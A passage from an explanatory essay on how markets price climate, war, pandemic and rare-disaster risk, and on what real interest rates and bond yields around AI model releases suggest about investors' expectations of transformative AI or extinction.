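Ľuboš Pástor, Robert Stambaugh and Lucian Taylor showed in *Dissecting Green Returns* (2022) that this problem can also make green shares look better than they are. Suppose a wind company pays $5 a share forever and investors want 8%, so the share costs $62.50. Public concern about the climate then grows, and investors accept 7% from a green company. The price jumps to $71.43, and the owner earns 22% that year, including the dividend. After that, the share earns only 7%. A researcher who averages returns over a few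 years that include the jump will conclude that green shares earn more, even though they now earn less. Pástor and colleagues found that green shares' high returns in the 2010s came largely from unexpected increases in concern about the climate.

Bonds avoid much of this difficulty because their promised yields are known in advance. The German government has issued pairs of nearly identical bonds, one of which funds green spending, and the green one usually yields a few basis points less. Some investors will therefore accept slightly less income for a green label, but the gap in yields doesn't measure transition risk, because the same government repays both bonds.

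Event studies, which test whether prices moved unusually around the date of a piece of news, give the clearest sign that transition risk matters to shareholders. Stefano Ramelli, Alexander Wagner and colleagues found that carbon-intensive companies gained after Trump's election in 2016. So did companies with strong climate policies, particularly those with long-term owners, who may have expected a later president to reverse course. Joe Biden did so after 2020, and Trump reversed course again in 2025. Policy that changes with each election is hard to price steadily, and the evidence for a lasting carbon premium is weak.

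### Investors on the eve of war and pandemic

In June 1914, investors in London, Paris and Berlin held large amounts of bonds issued by countries that would soon be at war. The historian Niall Ferguson found that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June had hardly any effect on the bonds' prices. Prices fell steeply only in the last days of July, after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia. The London and New York stock exchanges both closed on 31 July and stayed closed for months, so investors who had waited could no longer sell easily. Many later lost everything on Russian bonds, which the Bolsheviks refused to repay, and on German ones, which inflation made worthless.

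Ferguson sees this as a failure to recognise the danger. But the great powers had already been through crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, Bosnia in 1908 and the Balkans in 1912, and none had led to a general war. Suppose each crisis carried a 5% chance of a war that would halve the value of a bond. Leaving aside any risk premium, the bond's price should have fallen by 2.5% and recovered when the crisis passed. Such a small move would look complacent to a historian who knows what happened next. Investors may instead have put the odds at nearly zero, and it is hard to tell from prices which explanation is right.

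In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, the feared disaster did not happen. President Kennedy announced on the evening of 22 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The S&P 500 index of American shares fell by a little under 3% the next day and recovered the loss the day after. It had fallen by more than twice as much on 28 May that year, when there was no threat of war. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen.

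If investors had believed those odds and expected war to wipe out their shares, prices should have fallen by a third or more. They may have thought war much less likely, and they turned out to be right. They may also have seen no point in selling, since cash would have been useless after a nuclear war.

In January 2020, Chinese authorities closed off the city of Wuhan to contain a new coronavirus. The S&P 500 rose about 2% over the next four weeks to a record on 19 February, then fell 34% in less than five weeks. Ramelli and Wagner found that shares of American companies that traded heavily with China were already doing worse than others in January and early February. Investors had understood that factories in Wuhan would close and had marked down the companies that relied on them, but they had not marked down American restaurants and airlines for the risk of similar closures at home.

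Investors had some reason not to react sooner to COVID-19. SARS, which is caused by a related virus, had killed fewer than 800 people in 2003 before health officials contained it, and the 2009 swine flu pandemic was milder than many had feared. An investor who saw a 10% chance of a 34% crash should have paid about 3% less for shares, and shares often move that much in an ordinary month. When outbreaks in Italy in late February showed that containment had failed, share prices adjusted within days.

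Enormous government support helped the S&P 500 recover to a record high by 18 August. More than a million Americans eventually died of the disease, but share prices reflect expected profits, and the largest companies could keep making money through the pandemic.

### A bond that paid out too late

In 2017, the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds. These were catastrophe bonds, which pay a higher yield because buyers lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. Together with similar contracts, they promised up to $425 million to poor countries in an epidemic. Investors in the safer class earned about 6.5 percentage points above the usual interbank rate, and those in the riskier class about 11 points. Donor governments, mainly Japan and Germany, paid these premiums, roughly $25 million a year.

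The yield was a rare market price for pandemic risk. If investors had wanted no reward for bearing risk, 11 points would imply about a one-in-nine chance each year of losing their whole stake. They presumably wanted some reward, so they must have thought the chance was lower. But the price applied only to the events the contract defined. For a coronavirus, the riskier class paid out only if at least 250 people had died, at least 20 of them in a second country, 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began, and cases were still growing.

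The payout conditions on the World Bank's pandemic bonds protected investors from paying for small outbreaks and made the risk easier to model, but they also delayed the money until it was much less useful. An Ebola epidemic killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people died outside the country. COVID-19 met the conditions only in mid-April 2020, eleven weeks after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. The scheme then paid about $196 million to 64 countries, and the World Bank did not renew it.

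Investors eventually lost money on the bonds, so the bonds did transfer risk. A contract that paid a smaller sum when spread between countries was first confirmed might have done far more good, but it would have paid out more often and cost donors more. Under the contract, neither side lost money from deaths that a faster payment might have prevented, so neither had to put a price on delay.

### Barro's rare disasters

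If prices hardly move before catastrophes, investors may have priced in the risk all along. Thomas Rietz proposed this in 1988, and the Harvard economist Robert Barro developed the idea in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006) to explain why American shares had earned about six percentage points a year more than safe government debt. Ordinary recessions are too mild to explain why investors would demand so much extra return.

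Barro collected data for 35 countries over the twentieth century and counted 60 disasters in which output per person fell by 15% or more, mostly in the world wars and the Great Depression. That is 60 disasters in 3,500 country-years, or a chance of about 1.7% a year. The average fall was 29%, and the worst was 64%. In a simplified version of his model, the risk premium on shares is

η × σ² + p × E[b × ((1 − b)^−η − 1)].

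The first term is the reward for bearing ordinary ups and downs, where σ is how much consumption varies in normal years. With σ at 2% and η at 4, it is only 0.16 percentage points. In the second term, p is the yearly chance of a disaster, b is the fraction of both consumption and the stocks' payoff that the disaster destroys, and E is the average over disasters of different sizes. The factor (1 − b)^−η is how much more an extra dollar matters in a disaster than in normal times. With η at 4, a dollar matters 16 times as much if consumption halves.

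The result depends mostly on the largest disasters. If every disaster cut consumption by exactly 29%, the second term would be about 1.4 points. If one in five halved consumption and the rest cut it by 24%, the average would be nearly the same, but the term would rise to 3.2 points. Using the falls that countries actually suffered, Barro could explain much of the historical premium.

On this view, a share price is always somewhat lower because of wars that may never happen. The return on shares in a peaceful country also overstates what investors expected, because they were rewarded for bearing the risk of a disaster that didn't come. Barro (2009) later estimated that society would give up about 20% of its output every year to remove the risk of such disasters, compared with about 1.5% for ordinary recessions. By then he had changed part of the model, because in the original a higher chance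 of disaster could raise share prices, much as news of danger raised the invented share price by four cents.

The economist George Constantinides objected that Barro treated falls over several years as if they happened at once. A drop of 29% over four years is easier to bear than the same drop overnight, so the true premium should be smaller. Another explanation for the high return is luck, because researchers have mostly studied America, whose market survived, while investors in Russian shares lost everything after 1917 and investors in Chinese shares after 1949. Barro's use of 35 countries reduces this problem, but he still has no direct measure of the odds investors assigned to disaster. His model also fits a world war far better than extinction, because the disasters he studied left most people alive to spend whatever their shares still paid.

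### Where prices move early and where they move late

Prices tend to move before the damage when a risk is local, measurable and near. Second-home buyers and bond investors reacted to forecasts of rising seas, and weather traders kept up with climate science. In early 2020, investors quickly marked down companies that depended on China. When a risk is global, unprecedented or dependent on political decisions, prices tend to respond late, as in July 1914 and February 2020, or in an uncertain direction, as with the carbon premium.

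One reason is that local risks are easier to trade on. An investor who thinks one coastal town is overpriced can sell there and buy inland. Someone who thinks share prices across the market don't reflect the risk of a pandemic has to sell shares and wait, perhaps for years, while clients complain about missed gains. Evidence about local risks also arrives sooner, and investors who misjudge them lose money to those who don't.

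Markets can be slow to price even local, measurable climate risks. Florida house prices took years to react to a risk that was on public maps. Bernstein and colleagues cite research by Harrison Hong and others which found that food companies' share prices did not reflect predictable increases in drought until the harm had happened. Drought is among the most local and measurable climate risks, so measuring a risk is not enough; people who trade the asset also have to pay attention to it.

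Part of the pattern may come from how economists work. To find that buyers discount a house for flood risk, a researcher needs a similar house without the risk. No such comparison exists for a danger that affects every asset. If investors had marked down all shares by 3% in 2019 because of pandemics, no study that compares one company with another would have detected it. The lack of evidence that markets price global risks is therefore a weaker reason to think investors ignore them than it seems. Still, the speed of the falls in 1914 and 2020 suggests that investors had priced in little.

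The record also leans towards disasters that happened, because people rarely study the prices before a war that never broke out. In 1976, the American government vaccinated over 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread. An investor who sold shares over that scare and each later one would have missed a good deal of the market's growth. To judge whether prices understated the risk in 1914 or 2020, a researcher would have to list every serious scare in advance, estimate the odds implied by prices each time, and compare them with how often disaster followed. Weather futures allow this kind of test, since hundreds of monthly contracts have settled against measured temperatures. With only two world wars and a few severe pandemics in a century, even a perfect list of scares would leave the answer very uncertain.

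## Would interest rates rise if investors expected transformative AI or extinction?

If a catastrophe threatened every company and every house, economists would have no unaffected asset for comparison. The prospect of it should still change the interest rate people demand on long-term loans, because lenders care what the money will be worth to them when they are repaid. The prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change growth or living standards at least as much as the industrial revolution did, should also affect these rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that it would raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, whether investors expected such AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

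The three economists had first made the argument that January on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers thought transformative AI might be only years away. Real rates were low, so Chow and colleagues argued that either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely for decades, or investors were wrong and anyone who knew better could make a great deal of money.

### Why riches and extinction both discourage saving

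Suppose a woman is deciding whether to lend one more dollar for a year. The dollar costs her u′(c₀), the extra wellbeing she would get from spending it today. A year later she gets back 1 + r dollars, each worth u′(c₁) to her. She discounts them for impatience, δ, and for the chance h that she won't be alive to spend them. She has lent the right amount when the cost equals the average benefit:

u′(c₀) = e^(−δ) × e^(−h) × (1 + r) × E[u′(c₁)].

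As in Ramsey's formula, let η measure how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer, so that u′(c) = c^(−η). Suppose also that consumption growth follows a bell curve with average g and standard deviation σ. The average value of a future dollar, compared with a dollar today, is then e^(−η × g + ½ × η² × σ²). Taking logarithms gives

r = δ + η × g + h − ½ × η² × σ².

The first two terms are Ramsey's formula. The third is the hazard rate of extinction. The last is a deduction for uncertainty, because people who are unsure how rich they will be save extra in case they end up poorer.

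If impatience is 1%, η is 1 and growth is 1%, the real rate is 2%, ignoring uncertainty. Chow and colleagues define beneficial transformative AI as AI that raises growth to at least 30% a year. Growth of 30% would raise the real rate to 31%. Someone who expects to be 30% richer next year has little reason to save and a good reason to borrow. If nearly everyone expects this, borrowers have to offer a much higher rate to find lenders.

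Expecting extinction would also raise interest rates. In the forum post, Chow and colleagues imagine someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and expects the same income otherwise. At an interest rate of zero, she can borrow $10 and expect to repay only $5 on average, because she will repay only if humanity survives. She will want to keep borrowing until the rate reaches 100%.

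Expecting a disaster that people would survive lowers the interest rate, because it reduces expected growth and adds to uncertainty. The deduction for uncertainty is normally tiny. With η at 2 and a standard deviation of growth of 2%, it is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but with a standard deviation of 10% it would be two percentage points. If AI made people much less sure of their future incomes, the larger deduction could offset the effect of a sizeable rise in expected growth on the rate.

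### Does the rule hold in practice?

Economists had long struggled to find a link between growth and real interest rates, partly because most bonds pay a fixed sum that inflation erodes, so calculating a real rate requires guessing how much inflation investors expected. Chow and colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, such as the TIPS that the US Treasury has issued since 1997. They found that when 10-year real rates were higher in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, growth over the following decade was usually higher too. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the decades overlap and the four economies tend to boom and slump together.

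They also compared real rates with professional forecasts of growth over ten years, from surveys covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point. The average was about 0.5, roughly half of what the rule gives with η at 1. Expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates, so other factors clearly matter more in ordinary times. A causal test using patent news was still unfinished in the 2023 paper. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports that a 2026 version of the paper again finds a positive link between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth, in contrast to earlier research.

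None of these countries expected growth close to 30%. If the average response, a 0.5-point rise in real rates for each point of expected growth, held at that level too, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by 14 points. Even a response a quarter as strong would raise them by 3.5 points, which would be easy to notice.

Nobody has measured how interest rates respond to a changing risk of extinction, so the evidence comes from people whose expectations about their own lifespans changed. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy, and people in the areas that got it earlier saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment there, researchers corrected people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in crops and livestock. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for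 Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

These studies of individual mortality risk may understate the effect of extinction risk, because someone who may die young can still save for her children, and extinction would remove that motive too. But the studies may also be a poor guide to how investors would behave, since deciding to skip college is very different from deciding to sell a bond.

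Fear of nuclear war should be a closer match, and the economist Joel Slemrod studied its effect on saving in the 1980s and early 1990s. Chow and colleagues describe this research inconsistently. In the forum post, they wrote that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. In the paper, they wrote that greater fear went with higher saving in a 1990 survey of 431 Americans and in American data during the Cold War, but with lower saving in a comparison of 19 rich countries. The forum post is probably right about the survey, since Slemrod and Bruce Russett published it under the title *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. These are all correlations in small samples. Many people also expected to survive a nuclear war, which is a reason to save more.

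### How far would yields move?

A bond that pays $100 in 30 years and costs $55 today yields about 2% a year. If investors come to believe there is a 20% chance that nobody will be left to be repaid by then, the bond's value falls by a fifth, to $44. Spread over 30 years, that loss raises the yield by only about 0.74 percentage points. If p is the chance of extinction before the bond falls due and T is the number of years until then, the yield rises by −ln(1 − p) / T. The same 20% chance within ten years would add about 2.2 points to the yield on a ten-year bond.

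| Chance that nobody is left to be repaid | Rise in 10-year yield if the risk falls within 10 years | Rise in 30-year yield if the risk falls within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Long-term real rates often move by more than 0.74 percentage points for reasons unrelated to extinction. The 30-year US real rate rose from −0.4% to 1.6% in 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute to inflation, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Someone watching only the 30-year yield could therefore miss a one-in-five chance of human extinction.

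Comparing yields on bonds of different lengths helps show when investors expect the risk. If the 20% risk were concentrated in the next ten years, the ten-year yield would rise by 2.2 percentage points and the 30-year yield by 0.74. If the same risk were spread evenly over 30 years, both would rise by 0.74.

Expected riches have almost the same effect on a bond as expected extinction. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be about 14 times richer, and with η at 1 an extra dollar would matter only a fourteenth as much. In the forum post, Chow and colleagues combined the two possibilities. They used forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising to 4% a year from 2037. They assumed a 15% chance that this AI would kill everyone and an 85% chance that growth would jump to 30%. The resulting 30-year real rate was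 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. Changing the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raised the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A high real rate would therefore be a sign that investors expected something enormous, but it would give hardly any information about whether they expected it to be good or bad.

Shorter timelines have much larger effects. If transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and the yearly chance stayed the same afterwards, the 30-year rate would rise by 6.5 percentage points. With a 50% chance within five years, it would rise by 13 points. Real rates had never exceeded 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues used, so they concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years. They were less certain about longer timelines. A 20% chance by 2043 would add only 1.1 points, and a 10% chance only half a point.

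An AI boom that fell well short of 30% growth would be even harder to see in interest rates. Wachter and Wachter estimated that big technology companies' capital spending makes sense if AI adds about 5% to American output by 2030. If consumption rose by the same 5% and stayed that much higher, the 30-year real rate would rise by only about 0.16 percentage points with η at 1. The managers who approve this spending and the investors who buy 30-year bonds may therefore agree about AI much more than they appear to.

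### How could someone sure of short timelines profit?

Someone who thinks investors underestimate AI can short bonds, which means borrowing them, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less after yields rise. The gain depends on a bond's duration, which is roughly the percentage its price falls when its yield rises by one point. Using this approximation, Chow and colleagues calculated that a three-point rise in yields would cut the price of a bond with a duration of 20 years by 60%. The exact figure for a bond with a single payment in 20 years is about 45%, which would still give the short seller a very good return. Chow and colleagues also estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in the US Treasury market alone. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written publicly that he was shorting 30-year government bonds.

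The other option is to borrow for as long as possible and spend the money now. Suppose a homeowner who is sure that AI will end the world in ten years borrows $300,000 against her house for 30 years at 6%. Her payments are about $21,600 a year. If she is right, she pays about $216,000 and never repays the rest. If AI makes her enormously rich, she can easily make the remaining payments. Chow and colleagues suggest that people who expect transformative AI soon could borrow this way to pay for AI safety research, which would also make the money useful in the case they fear most.

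Both plans can go badly wrong before the prediction comes true. Suppose an investor has $25,000 and shorts $100,000 of bonds with a duration of 20 years. If yields first fall by one point, the bonds rise to about $122,000, and she has lost nearly all her money. Her broker will demand more cash (a margin call) and close the bet if she can't pay. Even if she is right about AI, she could go bankrupt before other investors agree with her. She could also profit for reasons unrelated to AI. A similar bet made at the start of 2022 would have earned about a third of the bonds' value by the end of the year, probably without any change in what investors thought about AI.

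Borrowers face different limits. Banks lend against income and property, and they won't lend more to someone because she expects the world to end. The homeowner in the example could borrow $300,000 only because she had a house to use as collateral. If AI replaces her job without making her rich, she will lose the house.

An investor who shorts bonds because she expects extinction benefits only if yields rise early enough for her to spend the profit. Chow and colleagues reply that this matters only if AI goes from harmless to lethal almost overnight and investors don't see it coming. Borrowing and spending the money now avoids the problem, because it works even if yields never rise. A short seller who expects abundance faces a similar problem, since her profit would arrive just as money was about to matter much less.

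These obstacles make low interest rates poor evidence that people with short timelines are wrong. A few well-informed people with little capital can't move the market for US government debt, and most of them would be sensible not to try. A trader at a large firm would have trouble too. One commenter on the forum post pointed out that the trading firm Jane Street doesn't make interest-rate bets that may take years to pay off, and that an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

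Obstacles such as borrowing and margin calls do much less to explain low rates if most investors expect transformative AI soon. Investors who already own bonds can sell them without borrowing or facing a margin call, and households can save less. Some large investors, such as pension funds and life insurers, would keep their long-term bonds anyway to match payments they have promised decades ahead. But if a large majority of other investors expected riches or extinction within ten years, their selling should still raise yields.

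In *Basil Halperin*, Halperin told the podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin that the price is roughly an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. For example, suppose investors with a tenth of all wealth were certain of extinction within 30 years and the rest thought it impossible. The average chance would be 10%, and the 30-year yield would rise by about 0.35 percentage points. A sizeable minority could therefore hold extreme views without noticeably affecting the price.

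Another reader of the forum post objected that most traders had no opinion about transformative AI, so market prices couldn't reflect one. Others replied that anyone who noticed such a large mispricing would have a strong reason to trade on it. The objection was stronger in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, than it is now that AI companies warn of extinction in their prospectuses. But these warnings don't require bond traders to estimate the risk, and traders whose performance is reviewed every year have little reason to.

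### Could AI push interest rates down?

The rule assumes that everyone's consumption grows together. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models in which it doesn't, with opposite results.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that transformative AI takes over all human work, and that the income from this work then goes to the owners of capital in proportion to their wealth when the AI arrives. Each household therefore saves more to try to own more capital than others by then. Because they all do this, they give up consumption without getting ahead of one another.

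More saving would normally lower interest rates. In Maresca's model it lowers the return on capital, but interest rates rise because only capital gives its owner a claim on future AI labour. Suppose there is a 3% chance that AI arrives next year and $100 of capital would then bring its owner AI labour worth $300. Ignoring any change in how much a dollar is worth to the owner by then, the claim is worth $9 today. A bond carries no such claim, so it has to pay about nine percentage points more than capital earns from production. With timelines fitted to forecasts from Cotra and the forecasting website Metaculus, Maresca finds that one-year real rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the race to accumulate capital.

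If this model is right, the rates of recent years are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon. But Maresca assumes the link between wealth and AI labour without explaining how it would come about, and heavy taxes on the winners would weaken it. He also assumes that all households believe the forecasts, though he notes that the average household probably doesn't.

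His newer model predicts the opposite. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the risk premium on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may lose wages. Workers who fear for their jobs want to save even when the economy is growing fast.

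The effect can be large. If a worker with η = 2 sees a 1% chance each year that her consumption will halve, a dollar would be worth four times as much to her after that loss. This raises the average value of a future dollar by 3%, so she will accept an interest rate about three points lower. That would cancel out the rise in interest rates from a 3% yearly chance of extinction.

The owners of AI could undo this by borrowing from worried workers, since the owners expect to be rich and would like to spend some of the money now. Chow and colleagues made this point in 2023, arguing that the wishes of the wealthy would dominate interest rates because the wealthy hold most of the assets. The two sides disagree about how much the future winners would borrow. They would borrow less if they couldn't tell in advance who the winners would be, or if lenders wouldn't accept AI shares as collateral. They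 also might not want to spend more. Andrews and Farboodi cite the economist Ricardo Caballero, who argues that gains from AI go mainly to households that save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. If owners save 40 cents of an extra dollar and workers save 5, moving $1 trillion from workers to owners adds $350 billion to saving, which pushes rates down.

Better products could also keep people saving. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth can bring new and better goods as well as more of the old ones. If AI produces a cure for a disease in 2045, a dollar saved until then may be worth more than a dollar today, even to someone who is much richer by then. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. The link could also break if people judged their consumption only against other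 people's, because growth that lifted everyone equally would then leave an extra dollar as valuable as before. These objections leave open the possibility that investors expect abundance, but they don't help to explain why rates would stay low if investors expected extinction, after which there would be no new goods to buy and no one to compare oneself with.

A chance of stagnation could hide both. In the forum post, Chow and colleagues added a 20% chance that growth would stop for good by 2053, and the effect of Cotra's timelines on the 30-year rate fell from about 3 percentage points to 2.1. They set η at 1, and the offset is much stronger if η is higher. Suppose people expect consumption to grow by 1.8% a year, but there is a 20% chance of extinction within 30 years. With η at 2, a 10% chance that living standards in 30 years would be no higher than today is enough to cancel the extinction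 risk's whole effect on the 30-year yield. With η at 1, it would take a 28% chance. Bond yields could therefore easily look normal even if investors thought AI might either kill everyone or leave survivors poor.

### Real yields in 2026

In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. In his interview with Benzell and Fradkin, he gave 2.6% for 30 years and 1.8% for ten years, the latter in line with the past 25 years. These figures predate the fall in AI shares in October and November, which may have changed yields.

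From the end of 2022 to March 2026, the 30-year real rate rose by about 1.15 points. If AI were the only cause, the forum model would imply that investors had raised their estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2043 from zero to about 20%. But Halperin thinks the rise since the pandemic is probably due to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. Government deficits have also pushed up yields.

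AI may also raise yields even if no one expects it to transform the economy. Halperin thinks borrowing for data centres is probably already pushing up interest rates. He cites a Meta bond of about $27 billion, which he believed was the largest ever issued by a company with a good credit rating. Such borrowing would raise rates even if the data centres turned out to be a mistake.

Other effects of AI may be holding yields down. Analysts at the bond manager PIMCO argue that AI could lower real rates for some years, because worried households save more and faster growth would improve the government's finances. Lenders who think the US Treasury has become a safer borrower will accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi found that Treasury yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models.

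If these effects were small, the ten-year yield would be the best guide to investors' expectations for the near future. A 20% chance of extinction or extreme abundance within ten years would add about 2.2 percentage points, so a yield of 1.8% would imply a yield of about −0.4% without AI. That is low but possible, since the ten-year real yield was below −1% as recently as March 2022. A 50% chance would imply a yield of about −5% without AI, far below any since the Treasury began selling inflation-protected bonds.

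## What happens to bond yields when new AI models are released?

The level of real interest rates is a poor guide to what investors expect from AI, because deficits and monetary policy also affect it. Changes in rates around AI news may be easier to interpret. An unusual move in yields around one release could be a coincidence, but if yields move the same way around most releases, investors are probably reacting to the models. In theory, a model that brings transformative AI closer should raise yields, whether investors expect riches or extinction, but Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around releases.

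### Thirty dates in three years

Andrews and Farboodi study bonds because a safe bond, unlike a share, pays the same whatever happens, so its price changes only when investors change how much they value future money. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 31 major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. These give 30 release dates, because GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out on the same day. Around the average release, Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell. A fall of 10 basis points is large for this market, since it raises the price of a bond with a single payment in 20 years by about 2%.

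Yields usually began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders see models early, such as the research organisation METR, which had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public. Any news that reached investors before the window opened would make the measured effect too small.

Sixteen of the 30 release dates are in 2025, and each window covers 30 trading days on either side of a release, so a day in 2025 falls into between three and four windows on average. Andrews and Farboodi handle this overlap by treating each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of nearby releases. If one model came out four days ago and another will come out in three days, today's change is the usual effect of being four days after a release plus the usual effect of being three days before one. The method assumes that all releases move yields in roughly the same way, which is hard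 to believe of models as different as GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

### Could the fall be luck?

Yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI, so even 30 random dates would show some average change. Andrews and Farboodi used two tests to estimate how often chance would produce a change as large as the one they saw. In a permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year as in the real list. In a time-shift test, they kept the real dates and shifted the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The time-shift test remains valid if one laboratory's release leads another to release sooner, but it needs many months of later data, so they had to drop the eight releases after early July 2025.

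Both tests produce a p-value, the chance of seeing a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. Researchers usually call a p-value below 0.05 significant and treat one between 0.05 and 0.10 as weak evidence. Andrews and Farboodi examined twelve combinations of bond type and maturity, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large change by chance. To correct for this, they compared the largest actual change with the largest change in each random set.

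| Releases | Permutation test, 15 days either side | Permutation test, 30 days either side | Time-shift test, 15 days either side | Time-shift test, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that moved forecasts of general AI earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that moved forecasts later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases together, the evidence is suggestive at best. The permutation test gives a significant result for the shorter window, but neither test does for the longer one. Testing two windows also makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance. Andrews and Farboodi suggest allowing for this by doubling the smaller of each test's two p-values, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. The shorter window may well be right, because little seems to happen more than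 15 days before a release, but that pattern comes from the same data as the tests.

Dropping any one release date makes little difference to the fall in yields. This matters for GPT-4 because Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before its release, and the panic over banks could have distorted yields in that window. Dropping some sets of two or three dates removes the statistical significance, though yields still fall. The fall at long maturities also remains after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

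### Good news and bad news about AI progress

A new AI model can be better or worse than people expected. Andrews and Farboodi classified releases using Metaculus, where forecasters estimate when a single AI system will first pass a set of tests of conversation, robotics and knowledge. They counted a release as good news about the speed of AI progress if the median forecast moved earlier in the weeks around it, and as bad news if the forecast moved later.

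Yields fell around the good-news releases and changed little around the others, consistent with the p-values in the table. Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the 30 releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved. For the shorter window, the two rankings were clearly related, with a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year inflation-protected bonds, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the longer window, they found no reliable link.

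This is better evidence than the average fall, because a coincidence would have to match both the dates and the direction of the forecasts. But the forecasts and yields changed over the same few weeks, so other news could have moved both.

If faster AI progress lowers yields, disappointing releases should raise them, but yields didn't rise around those releases. Andrews and Farboodi think the bad-news releases may not have been bad news overall. On another Metaculus question, the forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and 0.5 points around the others. Nearly all of these increases came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was already above 95% by the autumn of 2023. They therefore can't explain why yields didn't rise around disappointing releases in 2025.

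### How much would investors have to change their minds?

The formula for the real interest rate, r = δ + η × g + h, can be used to infer a change in beliefs from the fall in yields. Andrews and Farboodi looked at the rates investors accept for lending that starts ten years from now, by which time AI might have changed economic growth. Around the average release, these rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points compared with other dates. That fits a fall of 0.049 points in expected yearly growth if η is 2, or a fall of 0.098 points in h, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. h covers both extinction and abundance so great that extra money becomes useless, because either would make a bond worthless to its owner.

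These revisions become implausible when added up over 30 releases. Expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, leaving investors who started from 2% expecting near-stagnation. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points, so it must have been at least 2.93% before ChatGPT. That means investors saw about a 58% chance of extinction or boundless wealth over any 30-year period, which hardly anyone in the bond market believed in 2022. Either news on other days pushed beliefs back the other way, or the simple model is wrong.

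Greater uncertainty about growth doesn't explain the fall either. It would lower rates more for distant years than for nearer ones, because small differences in growth compound over time, but the fall was about the same for all the years Andrews and Farboodi examined.

### Lower growth, or less chance of doom or bliss

An early summary, MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, suggested that investors may not believe AI will do much for American living standards. But if investors had lost confidence in AI, yields should have fallen most around the releases that disappointed forecasters. The growth explanation works only if investors expect faster AI progress to make people poorer on average, perhaps through lost jobs. They would presumably also value shares less, yet Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved as they would around random dates.

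A lower chance of doom or bliss is also a poor explanation, because a model that brings general AI closer should make both more likely. A release could make investors think both less likely if they had feared something worse and the model turned out to be an ordinary product, but it would be odd for this to happen mainly when forecasters were impressed.

The price of Treasuries relative to inflation-protected bonds is a more direct test. Suppose a Treasury that pays out in 20 years costs $40, and an inflation-protected bond that pays out on the same day costs $60. If investors lower their estimate of the chance that money will be useless by then from 10% to 8%, both bonds gain 2.2% and the ratio of their prices stays at two-thirds. But the ratio rose around AI releases for bonds that pay out in nine years or more, with the strongest evidence at the longest maturities. Something else must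 have changed, and the obvious candidate is lower expected inflation. The test can't rule out that the chance of an extreme outcome changed as well, because that would not affect the ratio.

### More saving by the rich

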